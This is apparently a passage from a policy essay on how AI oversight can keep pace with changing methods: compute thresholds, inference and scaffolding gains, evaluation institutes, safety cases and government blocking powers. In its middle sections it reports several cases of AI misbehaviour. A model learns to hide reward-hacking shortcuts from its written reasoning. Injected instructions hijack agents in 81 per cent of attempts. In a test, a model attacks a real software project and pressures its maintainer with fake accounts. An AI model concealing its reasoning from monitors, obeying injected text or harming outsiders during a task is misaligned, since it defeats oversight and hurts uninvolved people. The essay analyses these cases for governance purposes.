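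OpenAI's later pretraining data show that larger pretraining runs explain little of this growth. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gap came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with less compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to the research group Epoch AI, reinforcement learning had used so little compute until then that companies gained more by expanding it than by expanding pretraining.

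The timing does not fully fit this account. The best score on an index that Epoch AI compiles rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, but OpenAI did not release o1 until five months later. Inference compute, reinforcement learning and written reasoning all increased within a few months of each other, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributed. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setting.

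### Inference in use and inference in training

In February 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord worked out what this meant for regulators in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He distinguished the inference compute customers use to run a finished model from the inference compute a company uses in its own training programme, because they affect oversight differently.

Ord's rule of thumb for inference during deployment is that ten times more inference compute improves a model about as much as five times more pretraining compute, so a hundredfold increase is worth about 25 times more pretraining. A model that falls below a legal threshold for training compute may therefore perform like one well above it. Many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference, but companies were raising that limit quickly. OpenAI had shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute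 as its smallest reasoning model.

Adding inference to the threshold would not solve the problem, because the amount of inference compute depends on how the model is used. A mathematician might use a thousand times the usual compute on a proof and the usual amount on an email, with the same model. Ord pointed out that the threshold was meant to identify dangerous models, and that counting inference would mean regulating how people use them.

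Ord explained inference in training with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017. It combined a neural network, which judged positions without looking ahead, with a search that used the network thousands of times to look ahead. The search played better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search would choose, and ran the search again with the improved network. After three days, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the network played at about the level of a human professional without search.

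A company might improve a language model in the same way without telling anyone outside, though nobody knew whether the method would work as well for language as for Go. The AI Act counts such computation towards its threshold, but Ord noted that the Act requires oversight only once the company deploys the model. Outsiders could lose track of how capable the best models were.

Caputo, writing at almost the same time, warned that pretraining might be reaching its limits and that laws built around it could be out of date as they took effect. There was reasonable evidence for this concern. In late 2024, unnamed employees of leading companies told Reuters that attempts to go well beyond GPT-4's size brought only modest gains. High-quality text was also running short. The public web held about 30 times as much text as GPT-4's training had used, but Ord cites court documents in which Meta's staff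 called a pirated library of books essential for matching the best scores.

### Pretraining speeds up again

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Companies normally keep such figures secret.

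Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR two days later. They fitted one straight line to the models before February 2026 and another to those after it. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the earlier line and 0.156 a year on the later one, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.022 means the model gives the correct next token about 2 per cent more probability on average, and a fall of 0.156 means about 17 per cent more.

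Scaling laws suggest a slowdown, because each further drop in loss requires multiplying compute. If a company had been doubling its pretraining compute every year, then under the 2020 scaling law, making loss fall seven times as fast would take roughly seven doublings a year, or a 128-fold increase in compute each year. More chips alone are unlikely to explain the faster drop, so better data or training methods probably account for much of it.

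In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured such improvements on a small scale by training models with each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the same amount of compute went about 44 times further in 2025 than in 2019. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold, so the exact figures may not hold for commercial models. But the results give another reason to doubt that a fixed number of operations marks a fixed level of ability.

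The sevenfold figure is uncertain. Only some of the 13 models came after the break, and METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons if the company did not correct for it. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but reports that OpenAI admits its test sample was small. The sample was also all code, so a company that put more code into its training data would raise its score more than its models' general ability.

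*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous poster on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. It argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in about March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the speed comes from catching up and will not last. Anthropic's figures give this some support. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because it had never levelled off before.

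Whichever explanation is right, pretraining had not ended. Raschka had argued in 2025 that it was merely less exciting than reinforcement learning, and in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) he sees the new data as confirmation. He would still like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which OpenAI did not publish. Ord had also allowed for this outcome, because he thought reasoning models might write good enough training text to revive pretraining. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that happened.

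This sequence shows how hard it is for the law to follow the latest technique. In February 2025, a regulator could reasonably have proposed replacing the training threshold with one based only on inference. If the change had taken a year, it would have come into force in February 2026, the month pretraining progress sped up. If it had taken as long as the AI Act, which took three years and four months from proposal to entry into force, it would arrive in mid-2028.

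The new data could lead regulators to make the opposite mistake and rely on loss alone. Pachocki published them partly to propose loss as a common yardstick for safety standards. But loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to get more from reinforcement learning. Between 2023 and 2025, capability scores rose while OpenAI's loss hardly moved. In 2026 its loss fell sharply, but neither Epoch's nor METR's capability index shows a matching change in trend. According to Techkoll, METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that progress in this can raise test scores while loss stays almost the same.

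### The same model in different hands

Every test of a model uses particular tools, a particular budget and particular information. Goemans and colleagues call improvements that do not come from the trained model itself "non-model gains", and divide them into three kinds.

Inference gain comes from running the model for longer. Researchers used a new technique of this kind to make a Qwen model with 4 billion weights perform as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini at its high setting. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, which is generally stronger, on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

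Systems gain comes from the software around the model, often called a scaffold. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. Google built both the model and the scaffold, but outsiders can build scaffolds too. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate one around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A scaffold costs far less than a pretraining run, and once someone publishes how to build one, anyone can copy it. As models improve, simple additions help less but complicated arrangements of several agents can help more, so developers find it harder to foresee what customers will build.

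Asset gain comes from something the developer does not have, such as classified data, special hardware or a government's knowledge of weapons. Nobody outside those governments can measure it well. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which specialised data gave the same performance improvement as 1,000 times more pretraining compute would have.

The paper's main concern is inference and systems gains, which are available to almost anyone. An evaluator testing a model before release cannot try every scaffold or budget, a problem the paper calls "elicitation failure".

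Ord expected inference scaling to make models with public weights less dangerous, because whoever downloads the weights must also pay for a lot of computing. Goemans and colleagues think it makes them more dangerous, because it narrows the gap between the best private models and the ones anyone can download without safeguards. Ord's argument fits a company that wants to serve a million customers with a downloaded model, since it must pay for inference for each of them. Goemans and colleagues' argument fits a criminal who needs only one working attack and pays for inference once.

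Nine of the paper's 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, and the other two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Google would benefit if regulators shifted some responsibility to the businesses that build on its models. But the paper does not propose that regulators stop overseeing models, and its examples come largely from published results that others can check.

### Weights that stay the same

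The assumption of fixed weights has held up better than the others. Most companies still train a model, freeze it and sell it. Goemans and colleagues explain that a network that keeps learning tends to lose old skills as it gains new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Until someone solves it, developers have a strong commercial reason to keep the weights fixed.

If continual learning becomes practical, testing a model before release will be a much weaker guide to how it behaves in use. The model could lose its safety training by accident as it learns other things, or a malicious user could teach it something harmful with corrupted data. Aircraft regulators and the FDA can restrict such changes, but the British and American institutes cannot, because they do not approve products.

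Even without continual learning, each set of weights is now replaced sooner. Mowshowitz's discussion of OpenAI's pretraining covers GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2, all released within about a year. By the time a ministry has read a report on one of these models, a newer one may have replaced it.

### Reasoning that people can read

Reasoning models write out thousands of words before answering, which gives evaluators far more text to read. But outsiders cannot check whether training has taught a model to leave things out of that text.

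Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, from October 2026, describes a training run with a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, which a reader of the reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

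This is dangerous because the text looked better afterwards, so a monitor that counted suspicious passages would have reported a large improvement. Google used the case to explain why it does not normally penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and other developers have made similar commitments. An institute that tests a finished model cannot tell whether the developer kept to its policy unless the developer examines its training runs, as Google did, and publishes the results.

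One company's training accident shows that written reasoning remains useful evidence only as long as developers take care not to train on it, and that a small mistake is enough to damage it. A single accident does not show how often reasoning misleads people in general.

### Looking inside the network

The alternative is to read the model's internal numbers, which a penalty on its words might not change. In 2023 some researchers hoped to eventually explain completely how a network reaches its answers. Anthropic's interpretability team, which has worked on this problem for years, changed its priorities on 3 December 2026. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* explains that a complete explanation has proved difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

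The most promising tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already builds monitors on them for its models in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The company has moved away from the most ambitious goal but has found a practical use for some of what it learned.

The institutes lost little by this, but it limits what they can fall back on if written reasoning becomes less trustworthy.

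### How the institutes adapted

The British and American institutes changed their tests quickly. They examined o1 together before its full release and published their results in December 2024, three months after the preview. They gave the model tools and let it attempt hacking exercises and software tasks as an agent. Britain's institute had already published Inspect, a program for running such tests, in May 2024. It had designed Inspect to let a model use tools over many steps, so it could add harder tasks without starting again.

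In January 2025 the American institute's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* examined attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. Existing attacks succeeded in 11 per cent of cases against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After specialists wrote new attacks for that model, the best one succeeded in 81 per cent. The model was the same both times, so a hurried evaluator who tried only the existing attacks would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable the agent was.

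The British institute later began to vary the amount of inference as well. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports the institute's tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, in simulated computer networks. One network required 32 steps, from first entry to theft of data. With a budget of 10 million tokens, average progress rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the researchers saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. Such results depend on the budget as well as the model, and someone with more money might get further.

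Longer tasks are also expensive to build, because researchers have to pay people to do them to find out how long they take. If three programmers each try 50 tasks, the work takes 75 minutes in total for 30-second tasks, 450 hours for three-hour tasks, and 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's working time, for week-long tasks. METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

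### An attack on a real project

Agent tests also created a hazard that question-and-answer tests never had. In July 2026 Britain's institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said nobody was harmed.

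The institute published a review in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the situation and found that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not reduce the rate of attacks. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful. A questionnaire would therefore have given a reassuring result for a model that went on to attack.

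Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were in a test. They may behave better in general, or only when they recognise a test, and a replay cannot easily separate the two. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Turning off the safeguards was reasonable because the institute wanted to know what the model could do at its best. Connecting it to the open internet while they were off was harder to justify. The EBR-II reactor, where engineers cut the coolant flow in 1986, was at a remote government site. Evaluators of agents need a similar separation, but tests on a fully sealed network may underestimate what an agent could do with the whole internet to search. The institute deserves credit for publishing a result that embarrassed it, and three months is quick for an accident report, compared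 with the almost two years the NTSB took over the 787's battery.

### Counting compute in Europe

The European Commission had to interpret a binding threshold, so it moved more slowly and changed less. In July 2025, 11 months after the AI Act came into force, it published guidelines on which models and companies are covered by the Act's rules for general-purpose AI. Developers must count reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute, which includes Ord's inference in training. The guidelines accept estimates because nobody can count the operations exactly.

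They also address companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Most businesses that fine-tune a model or build a scaffold around it stay well below that share. The compute that customers use afterwards does not count, so the threshold still depends on how a company made the model. The code of practice that accompanies the Act covers part of this gap. It requires monitoring after a model goes on sale, as Goemans and colleagues note.

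The guidelines were right to add the compute from pretraining and reinforcement learning together rather than switch from counting one to counting the other. The total therefore stayed meaningful when progress moved from one stage to the other and back. It is still a poor guide to the effects of inference during use and of scaffolds, and the Commission would need other tools for those.

### Months against years

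The institutes' responses look very fast beside those of the older regulators.

| New situation | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Preview of o1, September 2024 | British and American institutes publish joint tests of o1 | 3 months |
| British institute's test incident, July 2026 | Published review | 3 months |
| AI Act in force, August 2024 | Guidelines on counting compute | 11 months |
| FDA halts retrovirus trials after leukaemia cases, January 2003 | Advice to follow patients for 15 years | 3 years 10 months |
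| Congress orders a rule for all reactor types, January 2019 | Part 53 in force | 7 years 3 months |
| Committee on machine learning in aircraft, 2019 | Standard due at the end of 2026 | about 7 years |
| FAA and its European counterpart ask for a revised software standard, 2004 | FAA recognises DO-178C | 9 years |

Much of the difference comes from what each body had to produce. An institute that rewrites a test does not have to publish a proposal, answer 915 comments or defend the result in court. The older agencies were also quick when they did comparable work. The FDA stopped the retrovirus trials at once and took years only over the lasting advice, and EASA finished its first project on learning assurance in ten months. The fairest comparison is with the Commission, which took 11 months to explain an existing rule.

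The technology also moved faster. In the eight months between o1 and GPT-5, the length of task that OpenAI's best model could complete grew from 40 minutes to three hours, doubling about every four months. At that rate, the Commission's eleven months were long enough for two or three doublings. Aircraft makers introduce new designs 10 or 20 years apart, so even the 21 years between DO-178B and the FAA's recognition of its successor spanned only one or two generations of airliner. Relative to the pace of its technology, the Commission was no quicker than the FAA. If an institute takes three months to test a new model, the testing lasts most of a doubling period.

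## Proposals for AI oversight that outlasts one way of building AI

An institute that takes three months to test a model can't keep up by working slightly faster. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would instead make oversight depend less on how companies currently build AI. Some would keep the compute thresholds but make them easier to change. Others would regulate companies or the products built on their models, or let a government block a model altogether.

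### Keep the compute threshold and revise it

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them, but its provider can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of users.

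The Commission can change the number by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Article 51 lists more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change. California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The think tank wants Congress to have the American testing center develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

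*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties, most of which also use training compute as a first filter. Their thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. One draft treaty would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, while the researchers Heim and Koessler suggest a review every couple of months. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months, it falls by a factor of 2.7 in a year but only 1.2 in two months.

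Regulators would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the training-compute threshold. To keep covering models as capable as those of 2024, they would have to lower it, which would bring more small companies and universities under the law each year. To cover only the leading companies, they would have to raise it, and some models once considered risky would no longer be covered. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, thresholds should reflect the state of the art, which favours raising the threshold, but the efficiency gains the article lists are a reason to lower it.

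Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that even regular updates by experts cannot keep a training-compute threshold useful if ability increasingly comes from something other than training compute. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's vetoed bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether compute repeated after a training run crashes should count twice, and whether the law should cover a cheap model built to a more efficient design that a model above the threshold invented. The Commission's 2025 guidelines settled some such questions, but new training methods will raise others.

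The US air-quality programme is an encouraging precedent because its reviews changed what the standard measured. But the change took about 26 years, and the agency had health records linking particles to illness. AI regulators have no comparable data linking the number of computing operations to harm.

A definition based on capabilities has a less encouraging precedent. In 1996 the FDA could not define a "well-characterized" biotechnology product and had to list product types instead. A similar list of AI types would go out of date within months.

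American agencies would also have less legal freedom than the Commission to update a threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and that they expect Congress to authorise decisions of major importance explicitly. A US law would therefore need to give an agency explicit power to update its threshold. The threshold is still worth keeping as an easy-to-apply filter, provided that regulators use their power to designate models below it.

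### Regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to developers instead of models. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They counted five to ten American firms at the frontier. That group changes much more slowly than the models, and a legislator without technical training can keep track of it.

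Some proposals compare AI companies with banks. A pill does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, but one failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI developer can likewise create risks by failing to stop a spy from stealing a powerful algorithm, or by using a model with hidden faults to train the next one. Rules about individual models would not cover the stolen algorithm.

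Ball and Ramakrishnan do not specify the company's duties. At a minimum, it might have to report regularly on dangerous abilities it has found in its models and how it tested for them. With regular reports, no one would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Lawmakers could also require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or go as far as the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

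A company might try to avoid the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking regulators already treat companies under common control as one. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. A start-up that reproduced for $200 million what cost the leaders $1 billion two years earlier would stay outside the law, even if it published the model's weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

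The closest earlier attempt, the FDA's precertification pilot for software firms, conflicted with a law that required the agency to judge products rather than companies. A new statute could avoid that problem, but a company's record is limited evidence about its next product. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning about flight software, a record of ten safe models out of ten would justify only about 92 per cent confidence that the developer's eleventh will be safe. That is far too low when a failure could be catastrophic, so someone would still have to test the models.

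### Oversee what people build on the model

Company rules do little about a customer who builds something more capable on a company's model. To address such gains made outside the model, Goemans and colleagues propose supplementing model testing with oversight of systems, agents and cloud providers.

Under system governance, a firm that builds on a model shares responsibility for the result. Most language-learning apps and customer service programs add little to what the model can already do, so their makers would have no new duties. The maker of a coding agent much more capable than its underlying model might have to test the agent and add safeguards, as model developers do now. Regulators would have to find the few firms like this among a very large number of others.

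Agent governance covers what people allow an agent to do. It might limit the accounts an agent can reach and give the agent an identifier so investigators can trace its actions to someone. Testers would also study groups of agents, because a test of one model cannot show whether several would collude.

Cloud providers could check who their customers are, scan a selection of their activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual jumps in computing use. Each signal is weak alone. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are planning attacks. A scanner that catches 90 of the 100 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else produces about 10,000 suspects. If computing use has also jumped for 80 per cent of the attackers and 5 per cent of the innocent customers, keeping only suspects with a jump leaves about 570, of whom 72, or one in eight, are attackers. That proportion is low,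 but investigators could work through 570 cases. In practice the result would be worse, because legitimate security researchers would often trigger both signals.

Goemans and colleagues doubt that such monitoring would be legally and commercially viable at the scale required. Cloud providers have promised customers privacy, and some customers encrypt their work.

Another proposal is for model testers to ask what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than look for the absolute limit of what it can do, which no tester can find. A result for a small criminal group with $50,000 and a month to work would have clear limits, and testers would know to repeat the tests if computing became cheaper.

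Their paper responds to two objections under the heading "Alternative Views". The first is that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Google's bug-finding agent Big Sleep, for example, ran on a leading model. The authors reply that the most dangerous abilities may still appear first in the best models, but that more people can reach a dangerous level as cheaper models improve. The second is that these new forms of oversight are premature and would spread scarce staff across a patchwork of rules. The authors reply that governments should prepare before model testing has visibly failed.

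The first reply is convincing, but the second doesn't cover what an agency with a small staff should do first. Agent identifiers and better test questions seem cheap enough to start now, while monitoring cloud customers would need legal changes and far more research.

The case for testing the whole system resembles the lesson of the 787 battery, where a test that pierced one cell wrongly suggested that the complete, installed battery was safe. But Boeing was responsible for the whole aircraft and could not sell it without the FAA's approval, whereas nobody has to take responsibility for a scaffold that an anonymous programmer posts online.

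For such cases, Goemans and colleagues recommend making society harder to damage. The US government requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. This screening works whether would-be attackers learned their methods from a chatbot, an agent or a textbook, so a new kind of AI would not make it obsolete.

### Ask the developer for a safety case

A regulator could set a goal, such as no serious help to cyberattackers, and ask the developer to submit a safety case showing that its system meets the goal. The developer would choose the method. Scholefield and colleagues cite two proponents of AI treaties, Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety" before they go ahead. Under this approach, a regulator could refuse a model without first proving it dangerous.

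In 2024 Goemans and other researchers published a template for a safety case in which a developer argues that its model cannot do serious harm through hacking. The developer lists the ways this harm might happen, such as a novice using the model to attack a small company, and for each one chooses tasks that an attacker would have to complete. It then specifies the tools and computing budget for testing the model on those tasks and reports the results.

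The main claim could apply to any kind of AI, and a new development undermines specific parts of the argument supporting it. If someone publishes a better scaffold, the developer has to redo the tests that used the old one. If the model starts learning while in use, the developer can no longer assume that the tested version is the one on sale. Writing the argument out like this might have exposed the unstated assumption in Boeing's assessment of the 787 battery.

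The weakness is the shortage of good evidence. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. The researcher Righetti points out that a model that fails a biology quiz is probably not much use for making a biological weapon, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The first point holds only if the testers got the model's best performance. Righetti suggests more realistic tests, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps people without expertise.

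Arguments that a model lacks an ability will stop working as models improve. Once a model can hack well, its developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model won't attack without being asked. The second argument became much harder to make after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test.

British inspectors licensed Sizewell B under goal-setting rules, but they had operating data from similar plants and could refuse a licence. Licensing also took six years, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. A developer could reuse most of a safety case for its next model, as Boeing and Airbus reuse approved parts of older designs, but only if the new model is built in much the same way. So safety cases would save the regulator from rewriting its rules when the technology changes, but reviewers would still have to learn how to judge the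 new evidence.

### Let the government block a model

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the US government a power that its testing center lacks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a leading model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
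- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

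The government could block a release, or training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The power over internal use is an important difference from drug law, because an unapproved drug can't hurt the public while it stays in a laboratory, but an AI agent used only inside a company may have access to the internet.

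"Unacceptable risk" is a technology-neutral standard, but the waiting period depends on companies making AI in separate versions. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days. If a model learned continuously, there would be no clear date to start counting from.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, while the makers of many small, specialised models cannot. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, for example, they would use 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion budget but 20 per cent of a $100 million one.

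Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to an earlier version of the plan for a similar reason: Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei (2026) had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation brought such accusations.

Some of the plan's details count against the charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted legal protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Lawmakers could answer much of Sacks's objection by applying the law only to companies that spend more than $1 billion, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. But as VandeHei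 and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objects that the plan is too weak. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. A US agency could block every dangerous American model without affecting a Chinese one, so Lifland wants an international agreement.

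The United States already has an informal version of the blocking power. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms the order created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that it became one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

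This review is quick, and because it is not tied to a published test, officials can apply it to any kind of AI. But without such a test, companies cannot know in advance what evidence will satisfy officials, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies equally. Even in the Elevidys case, outsiders could read the FDA reviewers' objections. Amodei's demand for a defined process is the best part of his plan, whatever his motives.

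A body with the power to block models also needs people who can judge them. The Cato Institute writes that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. One answer is a self-regulatory organisation like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. All frontier developers would have to join, and its rules would legally bind them. Members could appeal to the government agency that supervised the organisation, and then to a federal court.

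Critics expect the industry either to capture such a body or to suffer under its rules. Aviation is a partial test, because the FAA relies on committee-written software standards and on company engineers. Its safety record is strong, but the last revision of DO-178, one of those standards, took about seven years, so industry expertise doesn't guarantee speed when competitors have to agree.

### Write few rules and let them expire

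Lawmakers could also write a few specific rules with end dates instead of trying to make rules last. For example, a two-year rule could require a developer to report within three days if an agent in a test reaches a computer outside the test network. The rule would be easy to follow and enforce, and it would be clearly temporary. Such temporary rules are one form of the timing rules that Cortez suggested.

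Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that any rule about the best way to use a technology writes today's assumptions into law. Their example is a broad 2025 Texas bill that covered AI systems with a material effect on decisions about jobs, loans and other services. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write a risk management plan, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

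But a narrow rule can miss a new danger, and an expiring one can leave a gap. The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. At that pace, a two-year rule would expire before a legislature could replace it, even if work on the replacement began on the first day. End dates therefore suit rules that an agency can renew quickly, such as the Commission's compute guidelines, which took 11 months. The Commission's power to amend the AI Act by delegated act lasts five years, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states' governments object.

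In 1976, Congress temporarily opened the FDA's 510(k) route to hip implants without a firm end date, and it stayed open to them for 40 years. A firm date might have prevented that, because the permission would have lapsed unless the FDA acted. But when a limit on AI companies expires, the companies gain if the government does nothing, so they have a reason to delay its replacement.

Lawmakers could avoid this by putting the end date on the permission. A company might be allowed to use a new model internally for six months, and then have to show again that its tests were still valid. Since companies now replace their best models within months, many would need a new permission by then anyway. But this would require a licensing agency, and neither the British nor the American institute is one.
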